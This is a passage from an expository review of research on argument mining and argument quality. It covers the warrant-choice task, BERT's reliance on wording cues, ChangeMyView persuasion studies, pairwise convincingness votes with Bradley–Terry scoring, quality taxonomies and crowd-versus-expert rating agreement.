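| Support or attack | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The program comes close to human annotators on the first two steps, but the simple rules also do surprisingly well. They rely mostly on position, which means that much of a student essay's structure can be predicted without understanding the text. One rule labels the first component of each body paragraph a claim and the others premises. Another labels everything in the second-to-last paragraph an attack, because writing guides recommend putting opposing arguments there.

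The program is weakest at identifying attacks, the only relation in a Dung framework. Its F1 for attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.70 for people. It had few examples to learn from, since only 219 of the corpus's 3,832 links were attacks. For the last three steps, the researchers gave the program components that people had marked, so those scores don't reflect segmentation errors.

Arguments are relatively easy to find in essays. Essays and legal texts usually signal their reasoning with connecting words, according to Lopes Cardoso, Sousa-Silva and colleagues (2023) in *Argumentation models and their use in corpus annotation*. Opinion articles often leave these words out and use irony or metaphor, and social media posts may be too short to show what the author meant.

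### Claims about a chosen topic

IBM's researchers started from a topic and looked for arguments about it in text written for other purposes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Automatic Detection of Claims and Evidence* (Aharoni, Polnarov and colleagues, 2014) presents 2,683 claims and pieces of evidence on 33 controversial topics, which annotators found by searching hundreds of Wikipedia articles.

In this approach, whether a sentence counts as a claim depends on the topic. "Tap water is as safe as bottled water" is relevant to a debate about a bottle ban but not to one about zoos. A related system by Ran Levy and colleagues, also from 2014, found sentences that contained a claim about the topic, marked where each claim began and ended, and ranked the results. This gives a debater usable material, and IBM later used mined claims and evidence in Project Debater. But it doesn't recover anyone's whole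 argument, and a sentence taken out of its article may lose a qualification made in the next sentence.

### What the labels leave out

Toulmin's model has six parts, but the essay and IBM schemes keep little more than claims and the reasons for them. There was a practical reason to simplify. Lopes Cardoso and colleagues report the philosopher James Freeman's criticism that warrants and backing mostly come up when a challenger asks for them, so annotators seldom find them in written text. Their survey found that most annotation projects simplify the theory they start from, in different ways.

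Stab and Gurevych's annotation scheme loses, among other things, the distinction theorists draw between linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, and convergent premises, each of which is a reason by itself. Suppose someone opposes a deposit scheme because it would cost two million and the council has one million. Neither fact is an objection without the other, but the annotation uses the same two arrows as it would for two independent reasons. If the council turns out to have three million, the argument fails, yet the graph still shows one intact reason against the deposit scheme. Stab and Gurevych replied that a later step could separate the two kinds of premises, and that theorists themselves dispute the distinction.

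Walton's argument schemes are missing too. Analysts added schemes and unstated premises to the Araucaria collection by hand, but Stab and Gurevych note that its reliability is unknown. Without schemes, a program may correctly label a water chemist's opinion as a premise, but that label gives no reason to check who employs the chemist.

These labels also record only what a writer offered as a reason, however bad it was. A program is scored as correct if it finds an absurd premise and links it to the claim it was meant to support. High mining scores therefore can't show that a program recognises arguments that deserve belief or that persuade.

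### Choosing the missing warrant

In 2016, Filip Boltužić and Jan Šnajder asked annotators to write down the unstated premises of arguments. The answers varied so much that Boltužić and Šnajder could offer only a preliminary analysis. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two possible warrants.

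Their method relied on the fact that one reason can often support opposite claims, depending on the warrant. In one example, someone argues that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The same reason could support keeping it legal if most house cats don't face enemies. Reversing that gives "most house cats face enemies", a plausible warrant for the original argument. Each test item has a reason, a claim and two opposing warrants, and the task is to pick the one that makes the reason support the claim.

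The researchers started with 5,000 reader comments from the *New York Times* debate pages. Online workers identified each commenter's position and reasons, wrote warrants for the opposite position, and then changed them as little as possible to fit the original one. Other workers checked the results. After the researchers discarded illogical and ambiguous cases, 1,970 items remained.

The correct warrant can be false. One commenter argued that marijuana isn't a gateway drug, since milk isn't one even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is that milk is similar to marijuana, because the argument depends on that bad analogy. The task thus tests whether someone can follow an argument, which they must do before judging whether to accept it.

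The 173 people surveyed scored 79.8% on average. Those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%, while familiarity with the topic made little difference. The best of the researchers' own models scored 56%, slightly better than guessing. In a 2018 competition on the task, one system reached about 71% and no other exceeded 60%.

### A near-human score without the argument

Google released BERT in 2018. The model learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text before anyone trained it on a particular task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained it 20 times on the warrant task. The best run scored 77%, less than three points below the average untrained person, and the median was 71%.

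Niven and Kao doubted BERT's result because the task requires knowledge that it doesn't supply. To solve one item, for example, a reader must know that Google is a search engine and understand how redirecting users affects their choices. BERT might have learned some of this in its earlier training, so they needed to test whether it had.

BERT still reached 71% accuracy in its best run when trained on the two warrants alone, without the reason or the claim. No one can solve the task properly this way, because whether "most house cats face enemies" is the right warrant depends on the claim.

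The wording of the warrants must have revealed the correct answers, and the strongest clue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". In 64% of items, it appeared in only one of the two warrants, and in those items that warrant was correct 61% of the time. This probably happened because adding "not" is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence, so workers used it when writing the warrants. "Not" can't have been the only clue, because it pointed to the right answer just 52% of the time on the test items. Niven and Kao also found weaker signals in common words and phrases such as "is", "do" and "cannot".

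They went further and argued that such clues explained the whole 77%. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which accounts for the remaining six points. This sum isn't convincing by itself because it uses only the best runs. The median score fell when they added either the reason or the claim.

Their second experiment is much stronger. They gave every test item a twin with the same reason and the same two warrants, but with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. The item about Google, slightly reworded, shows how this works:

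| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Rival search engines all send their users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send their users to Google | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google |

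A reader who follows the argument should get both right, but a program that relies on the wording of the warrants will choose the same one each time and get only one right. BERT, trained on the original items, now scored 53% in its best run, with a median of about 50%.

In the original study, Habernal and colleagues had already seen their models do no better than guessing when they added items with the opposite claim to the training data. They suggested that the opposing claims were too similar in wording for the models to tell apart.

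Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of BERT after this training, and the result shows that a system can match people's labels on arguments without following the arguments. The same could happen with a program trained on quality ratings if, for instance, longer texts tend to get higher ratings. But BERT was trained on only 1,210 items, many of which rewarded the shortcut, so the result doesn't show what it could have learned from better data. It also doesn't show how well the much more capable language models of the 2020s follow arguments.

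Choosing between two warrants is also much easier than supplying one. *DeepA2* (2021) is a framework for training language models to reconstruct whole arguments. For some of the training data, the researchers start with a logical form and use templates to turn it into ordinary sentences, so they know the correct reconstruction without asking annotators. But the framework uses short, isolated texts and ignores the wider context and specialist background knowledge that people often use to fill in what a writer left unsaid.

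## Learning from online debates which arguments convince (2015 to 2020)

Finding an argument's premises with a mining program doesn't show whether they would convince anyone. To train a program to recognise convincing arguments, researchers needed thousands of texts and some record of how well each had persuaded people. Web forums had both, because people argue there for free about hundreds of topics and, on some sites, vote for a winner or say that they have changed their minds.

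### A forum where people announce changed minds

ChangeMyView is a section of Reddit that opened in January 2013. A user posts an opinion, explains it in at least 500 characters and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions for *Winning Arguments* (2016), when the forum had about 211,000 subscribers. By March 2023 it had over 3 million users, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). AI developers have since used the forum to test how persuasive their models are.

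A delta is more direct evidence of persuasion than a convincingness vote, because it comes from the person whose mind changed. But the data have no control group, and the poster may have given up only part of the opinion. Posters who awarded any deltas gave 1.5 on average, which suggests that many changes were partial.

Simply comparing all the winning replies with all the losing ones would mostly show which opinions are easy to change. Tan and colleagues therefore matched each winning challenger with a losing challenger from the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

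J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose that, after dropping common words such as "the", one reply contains "deposit", "scheme", "cuts" and "litter", and another contains "deposit", "scheme", "reduces", "litter" and "jobs". They share three of six distinct words, so the index is 0.5. Both challengers in a pair faced the same person and probably made similar points, so differences in wording should stand out more. The researchers trained a classifier to pick the winner of each pair, using 3,456 pairs for training and 807 pairs from later discussions for testing.

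Picking the challenger who wrote more identified the winner about 60% of the time when only opening replies were counted, and about 66% when everything the challenger wrote in the exchange was counted. Measures of how much a reply's vocabulary overlapped with the original post raised both figures by about five points. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post, such as "bottle" or "river", but more of the common words that hold sentences together. This is plausibly because new content words often come with new information. Someone who wants bottles banned because they litter the river has already thought about litter, but may not have heard of a deposit scheme.

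Tan and colleagues removed the effect of length by cutting the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The overlap measures still beat guessing by about 14 points, and winning replies still had more links and calmer words. However, the classifier only counted the links, so it treated a link to a bogus source the same as a link to a good one.

Timing also affects success on the forum. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and arriving early helped even newcomers. Popularity may matter too, since users' votes affect the order in which Reddit displays replies. A missing delta therefore doesn't prove that an argument was weak. But these effects probably don't explain the results on matched pairs, because predicting the winner from order of arrival alone was right only 54.3% of the time.

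A harder problem is that the posters chose to take part. They had asked strangers to change their minds, which most people never do, yet about 70% of them gave no delta in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers. Tan and colleagues warned that less open-minded people might respond differently, and they made no causal claims about their findings. Testing whether new vocabulary changes minds would require an experiment that adds it to some replies and not to others.

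*Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) tried to model how a challenger's arguments interact with the poster's reasoning on the same forum. It started from the theory that persuasive arguments build on premises the hearer already accepts. Low word overlap between a reply and a post is compatible with that theory, since a challenger can agree that litter is bad and still introduce a new way to reduce it.

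### Votes from people with no stake in the debate

Habernal and Gurevych's convincingness votes avoid some of these problems, because the voters hadn't volunteered to be persuaded and didn't see who had posted first. Habernal and Gurevych took arguments of 10 to 110 words from 16 debates on two debate sites. They treated each side of a debate as a separate topic, which gave 32 topics with 25 to 35 arguments each. Workers compared every possible pair within a topic. About 3,900 people took part, and the project cost $5,520 including pilot studies, or roughly six cents a judgment.

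A statistical program combined the five votes on each pair into one label, giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable. The researchers discarded the least certain labels, which left 16,081 pairs. They then checked whether the labels could form a ranking, which is impossible if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They removed all ties and then about 1,100 other pairs that would have created such loops, which left 11,650. Most of the judgments fitted a ranking, but the cleaned data look more orderly than the workers' original answers.

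The researchers trained two programs on 31 topics and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every topic. One program, which used about 64,000 features, including words, spelling, readability and sentiment, picked the winner in 78% of pairs. The other, a neural network that read the words in order, did so in 76%. The feature-based program was right on 90% of the pairs in favour of banning plastic water bottles, but on only 67% of those arguing that a lousy father is better than none.

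They also derived a score for each argument from the labels and tested how well the programs predicted it. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.40 for the feature-based program and 0.35 for the network. Both programs could often predict which of two arguments would win, but they were much worse at ranking all the arguments on a topic that wasn't in their training data.

### Turning votes into scores

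Habernal and Gurevych calculated their scores with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. The Bradley–Terry model is a more direct way to turn pairwise votes into scores. It gives each argument a positive strength s, and the probability that a voter prefers argument i to argument j is

P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

An argument twice as strong as another should therefore win two thirds of the votes when people compare the two. Suppose 15 people compare three arguments for the bottle ban. A is a count of the bottles in the river, B is the claim that the tap water is just as good, and C is an insult to people who buy bottled water.

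| Pair | Votes | Actual share for the first | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 5 | 67% | 59% |
| B against C | 10 to 5 | 67% | 59% |
| A against C | 9 to 6 | 60% | 68% |

The first two rows suggest that A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C. A should then be four times as strong as C and win 12 of their 15 votes, but it won only 9. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the model uses the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. With C set to 1, these are about 1.44 for B and 2.09 for A. The predicted total for each argument then matches its actual total. For example, A's predicted share of the votes is 0.59 against B and 0.68 against C, so it should win 15 × (0.59 + 0.68), or about 19 votes, and it won 19.

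The strengths only show how the arguments compare with each other. Doubling all of them would leave every prediction the same, and if all three arguments were terrible, one would still come first. Estimating strengths spares researchers from collecting votes on every pair, which would mean 435 pairs for 30 arguments. *Differential Bias* (2022) mentions work by Gienapp and colleagues that used pairwise judgments of argument quality with as few comparisons as possible.

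### How much of the vote is length

Length predicted these votes well. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, ranked Habernal and Gurevych's arguments by length alone, which required no training, and got a rank correlation of 0.425, slightly better than either of the original programs.

Potash and colleagues also built a program that ignored word order and picked the winner in 82.5% of pairs. It couldn't distinguish "Tap water is safer than bottled water" from "Bottled water is safer than tap water", so it can't have followed the arguments, but it predicted the votes better than the network that read the words in sequence.

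When Habernal and Gurevych studied the voters' written explanations in later work, the most common ones were that the winning argument had more information, more reasons or better reasoning. Longer arguments usually have more room for these, so length may be a fair clue to something voters were right to value. But a program trained on the votes could learn to reward padding instead.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade other language models. Repeating the conclusion a few times made a message much more persuasive, even when the researchers kept its total length the same. This is evidence about language models as judges, and people may find the repetition irritating.

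In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM (2019) tried to remove the effect of length when comparing arguments. They collected arguments of 8 to 36 words from debaters and members of the public, paired those whose lengths differed by no more than 20%, and asked which argument in each pair most people would have preferred. They also compared a rule based only on length with a version of BERT trained on each set of pairs.

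| | Habernal and Gurevych's pairs | Length-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 76% | 55% |
| BERT | 83% | 80% |

BERT thus outperformed length by only 7 points on the older pairs but by 25 on the new ones. Voters' preferences clearly depend on more than length, and a program can predict some of the rest. But Toledo and colleagues made the task easier by choosing pairs that probably had a clear winner and dropping those on which fewer than 70% of voters agreed.

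The votes were also stable. When other workers judged 500 of the pairs again a few months later, the share of votes for each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. In 96.2% of 892 sets of three arguments, the votes formed no loop (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). Agreement between individual voters, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.42, compared with 0.10 when workers saw one argument at a time and said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. Comparing two arguments is probably easier than judging one alone, though some of the difference must come from choosing pairs that were likely to have a clear winner.

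*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) points out that capping arguments at 36 words avoids the bias towards length but also prevents deeper reasoning. An argument that states its evidence, explains why it matters and answers an objection will rarely fit in 36 words.

Researchers still use the older data. Two of the four datasets in *Persuasion Index* (2026) are Habernal and Gurevych's 11,650 argument pairs and the ChangeMyView discussions. A score on the argument pairs is impressive only if it is well above the 76% that can be achieved using length alone.

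### Readers who disagree about what convinces them

Combining several people's votes into one label hides how much they agreed, since a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote can both produce the label "A wins". Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to every vote preserves that difference but can still mislead. Suppose 50 readers care most about the environment, and 45 of them prefer an argument about river wildlife to one about the cost of clearing up bottles. Another 50 care most about local taxes, and 45 of them prefer the argument about cost. The total is 50–50, so the model rates the arguments as equally strong, although 90% of each group agreed on a favourite. Averaging over Bench-Capon's audiences causes the same problem.

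Three studies analyzed readers as well as arguments. For *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), Lukin, Anand and colleagues gave 637 online workers a short personality test and asked for their positions on issues such as gun control and the death penalty. The workers then read a balanced, professionally written summary, a factual forum exchange or an emotional one, and stated their position again. Across 5,185 responses, people who started near either end of the scale moved by 0.43 points on average, and the rest by 0.51. The balanced summaries moved people more than either kind of forum exchange.

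These shifts are hard to interpret because the study had no control group. The summaries argued for both sides, so the averages presumably counted movement in either direction. If so, anyone who didn't set the slider to exactly the same place again would have added to the apparent effect. The size of the shifts is also unclear, because the paper describes a slider from −5 to 5 but defines extreme positions on a scale from 1 to 5.

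Lukin and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a person's opinion would shift a lot in one direction, a lot in the other, or only a little. Adding data on the person's personality raised the program's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for the summaries. The researchers concluded that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. These scores alone don't support that conclusion, because a trait can improve predictions whether the people who have it shift more or less than others.

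In *Challenge or Empower*, El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) studied newspaper editorials, which seldom reverse anyone's position. They proposed that an effective editorial challenges readers who disagree with it and helps those who agree to argue their case better, or challenges both groups. Liberal and conservative annotators reported how 1,000 *New York Times* editorials affected them, and the reported effects differed significantly between the two groups. Only 1% of the editorials changed anyone's stance, while a little over 5% met the researchers' definition of effective. Because an editorial can meet that definition without persuading anyone, "effective" means something different here than in studies of changed minds.

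The largest of the three studies used debate.org, where two users argue opposite sides and other users vote. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes. Voters state their position before and after a debate and award points for convincing arguments, reliable sources, conduct and spelling. Many also give their political and religious views in their profiles.

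Durmus and Cardie used these records for two tasks. For debates between a liberal and a conservative, they predicted which side each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. For debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian, they looked only at voters who had changed their position and predicted which debater had convinced them. The table gives the accuracy for debates about politics, then for debates about religion.

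| Basis for the prediction | Politics: points awarded | Religion: changed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common winner | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| Language of the debate | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Whether voter and debater share an ideology | 80.4% | 65.4% |
| Both | 81.8% | 66.4% |

Durmus and Cardie concluded that prior beliefs matter more than language. The political result strongly supports this, although the comparison puts predictions from language at a slight disadvantage. A prediction based on the text is the same for every voter in a debate, so it could have been right for at most 75.4% of voters. But most of those voters may have agreed with their favourite debater from the start, so a conservative who awards points to a conservative may simply be supporting their own side.

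The religious debates are more relevant to persuasion because every voter counted had changed position. In those debates, shared ideology and language predicted the outcome equally well. In debates on all topics between people of different religious outlooks, the best predictions from the voter's beliefs were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for predictions from length alone. Beliefs therefore had a large advantage in predicting who got the points, but little or none in predicting who changed a voter's mind. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two tasks also differ in subject and kind of voter. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, and some may have trusted a fellow believer without finding the argument any better.

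*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) tried to separate what appeals to a particular audience from what appeals to people in general. Its model has one set of terms for how an argument suits each audience and another for the argument's overall popularity. On a large collection of debates, the text alone predicted the outcome 58.1% of the time and information about the speaker 61.1%. Removing the popularity terms made the predictions worse, so some speakers and arguments do better across audiences.

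## Defining argument quality and asking people to rate it (2017 to 2020)

A convincingness vote records which argument a reader preferred, but a student whose argument loses can't tell from the vote whether the argument needs better evidence, a clearer style or an answer to an obvious objection. Researchers also didn't agree on what they were predicting. Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed earlier systems and found that some scored "persuasiveness" or "argument strength" and others scored "prominence" or "relevance", with no agreed account of how these qualities were related. They decided to define the parts of quality first and then rate texts on each.

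### Fifteen dimensions

The taxonomy has an overall score, three main dimensions (cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness) and eleven sub-dimensions. Sub-dimensions are "local" if they concern the premises of a single argument and "global" if they concern the argument's role in the wider discussion.

The table below applies all fifteen to a text against banning plastic water bottles. Its author argues that a ban would hurt a struggling economy because Americans spend billions on bottled water, and making and advertising the bottles is also big business. The author also claims that compostable bottles could replace the plastic ones and that bottled water has a cleaner safety record than municipal water. The text ends with two web links.

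| Dimension | A text scores well if | Scores from the three raters (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | 3, 2, 3 |
| Local acceptability | its premises are rationally worthy of belief | 3, 3, 3 |
| Local relevance | its premises count for or against the conclusion | 3, 3, 3 |
| Local sufficiency | its premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | 3, 2, 3 |
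| **Effectiveness** | it persuades its audience, or strengthens their agreement | 3, 2, 3 |
| Credibility | it makes the author seem worth believing | 3, 3, 2 |
| Emotional appeal | it creates emotions that open the audience to the argument | 2, 2, 1 |
| Clarity | its language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary | 3, 3, 3 |
| Appropriateness | its style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion | 3, 3, 3 |
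| Arrangement | it presents the issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order | 3, 2, 3 |
| **Reasonableness** | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | 3, 3, 3 |
| Global acceptability | the audience accepts the use of these arguments and their wording | 3, 3, 3 |
| Global relevance | it helps people reach a final conclusion | 3, 2, 3 |
| Global sufficiency | it answers the objections one could expect | 3, 2, 3 |
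| **Overall quality** | it is good argumentation, all things considered | 3, 3, 3 |

The remark about compostable bottles answers the objection that bottles pollute, which helps explain the high score for global sufficiency. But it also weakens the author's main point. If compostable bottles can replace plastic ones, companies could keep selling water after a ban on plastic, and the ban would do less economic harm. Two of the three raters still gave the text full marks for sufficiency. All three gave it full marks for acceptability, which doesn't require a premise to be true. A rater could therefore accept the safety claim because it linked to a government website, without checking what the website said.

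The taxonomy doesn't address Perelman's question about the difference between arguments that win and arguments that ought to win. Wachsmuth and colleagues left out "strength" because its meaning was unclear, and "convincingness" because it was close to effectiveness and because theorists doubted that anyone could, or needed to, persuade the universal audience. In this scheme, whether an argument ought to win depends mostly on its cogency, since even reasonableness depends partly on what the audience will accept.

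### Three raters and 320 texts

Seven of the researchers first tried the scheme on 20 online comments. Agreement among the seven was poor, with an alpha of at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. Three raters then scored 320 texts from Habernal and Gurevych's debates. For each of the 32 topics, the researchers chose the five texts that crowd voters had ranked highest and five from the rest. All three raters judged 304 of the texts to be arguments.

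For the two raters who agreed most on each dimension, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, with 0.44 for cogency and 0.45 for effectiveness. These figures somewhat overstate agreement among the raters because they omit the pairs who agreed less.

For global sufficiency, at least two raters gave the same score to 98% of the texts, yet alpha was only 0.27 because 231 of the 304 texts had a majority score of 1. Few texts answered any objection, and only the one about compostable bottles had a majority score of 3.

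The raters also thought few of the texts would persuade anyone. The majority score for effectiveness was 1 for 184 texts and 3 for only nine. Half the collection came from the top of the crowd's rankings, but those rankings show only how arguments compare with each other.

### Good logic or one general impression

Effectiveness scores correlated with cogency scores at 0.81, more strongly than with any of effectiveness's own five sub-dimensions: arrangement (0.54), credibility (0.48), clarity (0.35), appropriateness (0.34) and emotional appeal (0.31). These raters' judgments of whether a text would persuade people correlated more with their ratings of its logic than with their ratings of its style or emotional appeal.

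As with the crowd's votes, these correlations may arise because good logic persuades people or because raters formed one general impression of each text. Wachsmuth and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each rater and then averaged them, so both scores always came from the same person.

The agreement figures help to separate these explanations. If cogent texts are the persuasive ones, and raters make independent mistakes when they judge the two qualities, then one rater's cogency and effectiveness scores should match no better than two raters' cogency scores do, because the mistakes would weaken both matches equally. But the correlation within raters was 0.81, while alpha between raters was about 0.45 at best. The comparison is rough, since alpha drops when one rater is stricter than another and a correlation doesn't. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a general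 impression accounts for part of the 0.81. Good logic may still persuade people, but this correlation is weak evidence that it does.

The reasons crowd workers gave for their votes, such as "not enough reasoning" or "off-topic", provide further evidence. Wachsmuth and colleagues grouped pairs of arguments by 17 such reasons and checked how often the winner also had the higher expert score. If the experts had distinguished cogency from effectiveness, some reasons should have matched one much better than the other. For 15 of the 17, the correlations with cogency and effectiveness differed by less than 0.1. The other two, "irrelevant reasons" and "makes you think", matched effectiveness better but covered only 16 and 26 pairs.

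A simpler explanation may account for part of the low correlation for emotional appeal, but probably not all of it. The majority score was 2 for 235 of the 304 texts, and Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest that many made no use of emotion, which would hide the effect of those that did. Credibility scores, however, were bunched almost as tightly and still correlated with effectiveness at 0.48. Nobody measured persuasion, so the result doesn't show that emotion fails to persuade.

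Voters' complaints that the losing argument had no credible evidence or facts matched the experts' scores for local acceptability (whether the premises deserved belief) surprisingly badly. The correlation for these pairs was 0.49, lower than the 0.58 for all pairs.

### The same texts in front of a crowd

Wachsmuth and colleagues also asked 102 crowd workers to rate the 304 texts on all fifteen dimensions, with ten ratings per text. They averaged these ratings and compared them with the experts' averages.

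| | Alpha, crowd average against expert average |
|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.54 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 |
| Reasonableness | 0.33 |
| Cogency | 0.27 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 |
| Global sufficiency | −0.17 |

Crowd workers and experts barely agreed about effectiveness. This is a problem because effectiveness depends on the audience, and the crowd probably resembles a debate site's audience more closely than three researchers do. The result was also unstable when the researchers split the ten workers for each text into two groups of five, with an alpha for effectiveness of 0.27 in one group and −0.06 in the other. A program that gave more weight to apparently reliable workers raised alpha for all ten to 0.31.

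Yet crowd votes on pairs of arguments had matched the experts' scores fairly well, for both effectiveness and overall quality. The two results are compatible if crowds and experts rank texts similarly but use the rating scale differently, because voting on pairs doesn't involve a scale. The experts gave most texts the lowest score for effectiveness, so a more generous crowd would lower alpha even if it put the texts in the same order.

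Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the crowd handled the task almost as well as the experts, since the experts didn't agree much with one another either. That conclusion is generous to the crowd, because an average of ten ratings is less noisy than a single rating and should therefore agree with the experts better than one expert agrees with another.

### What IBM asked its raters

IBM's researchers wanted ratings for a service they were building that collects short arguments from the public and turns the best ones into a speech. They asked raters to set aside their own opinion and say whether they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech on one side of the topic use the argument "as is". Toledo and colleagues were the first to use this question.

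Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked raters this question about 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, with ten raters per argument. The arguments were 35 to 210 characters long, and most came from crowd workers, who earned extra for good ones. "Racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" received the top score of 1. "We should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" received 0.05, perhaps partly because its errors make it unsuitable to read out as written.

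To get from yes-or-no answers to a score between 0 and 1, the researchers weighted each rater by reliability, meaning the rater's average agreement (Cohen's kappa) with other raters:

score = (total reliability of raters who said yes) / (total reliability of all raters)

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.3 recommends an argument and two raters with a reliability of 0.1 do not. The argument scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, although only one of the three recommended it. This weighting reduces the influence of careless raters, but also of careful raters with unusual standards. If most raters care about the economy and a few care about the environment, the few will look unreliable.

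Average reliability was only 0.12. The raters' average kappa was 0.83 when they identified which side an argument supported, so they weren't simply careless. They understood the arguments but disagreed about which ones to recommend. Averaging their ratings removes some of that noise. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten raters into two groups of five, the groups' average scores correlated at 0.42. A standard formula implies a correlation of about 0.59 between two groups of ten.

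The researchers asked other workers to compare pairs of arguments directly and dropped the pairs on which these workers disagreed most. In the remaining pairs, workers preferred the higher-scoring argument 66% of the time when the scores differed by no more than 0.25, and 90% of the time when they differed by 0.5 to 0.75. Large differences in score are therefore more trustworthy than small ones. BERT's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.52, compared with 0.21 for argument length alone.

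Asking people whether they would recommend an argument for a friend's speech seems to measure effectiveness more than cogency, since the friend has already chosen a side. Gretz and colleagues tested this by having three experts rate 100 arguments from 1 to 3 on ten of the fifteen dimensions. The average ratings of the top and bottom fifths of arguments differed most on global relevance (0.72) and effectiveness (0.64). But the researchers had left out credibility, emotional appeal, arrangement, appropriateness and reasonableness as unlikely to matter for such short texts, so the test couldn't have shown that any of these mattered more.

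### Four scores for longer texts

Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) used the taxonomy again in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, but with fewer scores and longer texts. Their collection, GAQCorpus, contains 5,285 texts of 70 to 200 words from a question-and-answer site, debate forums including ChangeMyView, and restaurant reviews. In the restaurant reviews, the star rating serves as the claim and the written review as its support.

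In pilot studies, four trained linguists had trouble telling the fifteen dimensions apart. The researchers therefore asked raters to score only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality from 1 to 5, and turned the sub-dimensions into questions to consider first. For example, raters would think about clarity and emotional appeal before scoring effectiveness.

The simpler guidelines seemed to work. A new crowd used them to rate 200 of Wachsmuth and colleagues' texts on the original three-point scale, and its agreement with the original experts on effectiveness reached an alpha of 0.48, up from 0.13. On the new texts, however, agreement between the crowd and the linguists varied greatly by source.

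| | Question-and-answer site | Debate forums | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Reasonableness | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Overall quality | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Raters agreed least on debate posts, which most of this research is about. Irony was one cause. In one post, a writer defended censorship on the grounds that people might otherwise challenge "Our Leader", and added that firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone agreed with him. Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2. One had taken the post literally, while another had seen irony and thought it worked well, so they were judging how well it argued for different conclusions.

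Lauscher and colleagues also tested what IBM's raters had been judging. They trained a version of BERT on their own scores and used it to predict IBM's. The correlations with IBM's scores were 0.313 for its effectiveness predictions, 0.311 for cogency and 0.304 for reasonableness. The researchers took this as a sign that IBM's scores mostly capture effectiveness, but the differences are far too small to support that.

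The reverse test provides stronger evidence. A model trained on IBM's scores scored 0.38 when predicting the effectiveness of debate posts, compared with 0.27 for cogency and 0.25 for reasonableness. The order was the same for the question-and-answer site, at 0.43, 0.37 and 0.35. A model trained on IBM's data seems to learn, more than anything else, what raters think will persuade.

### Whether highly rated messages persuade more people

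None of these projects checked whether reading an argument changed anyone's mind. The closest evidence comes from communication research. Health campaign designers often ask people to rate how persuasive draft messages are, then use the one that scores highest. Researchers call this rating "perceived effectiveness" and compare it with "actual effectiveness", the measured effect of a message on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

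For years, the evidence seemed to support the ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) combined 40 results, found an average correlation of 0.41 between the two, and concluded that ratings were valuable for designing campaigns. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed responses to messages that appeal to fear, and favoured the view that perceived effectiveness leads to actual effectiveness.

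Designers use these ratings to choose between messages. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, tested whether the ratings predict which message is more persuasive. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was also the more persuasive one in 58% of cases, which wasn't significantly different from guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rankings by perceived and actual effectiveness was −0.05.

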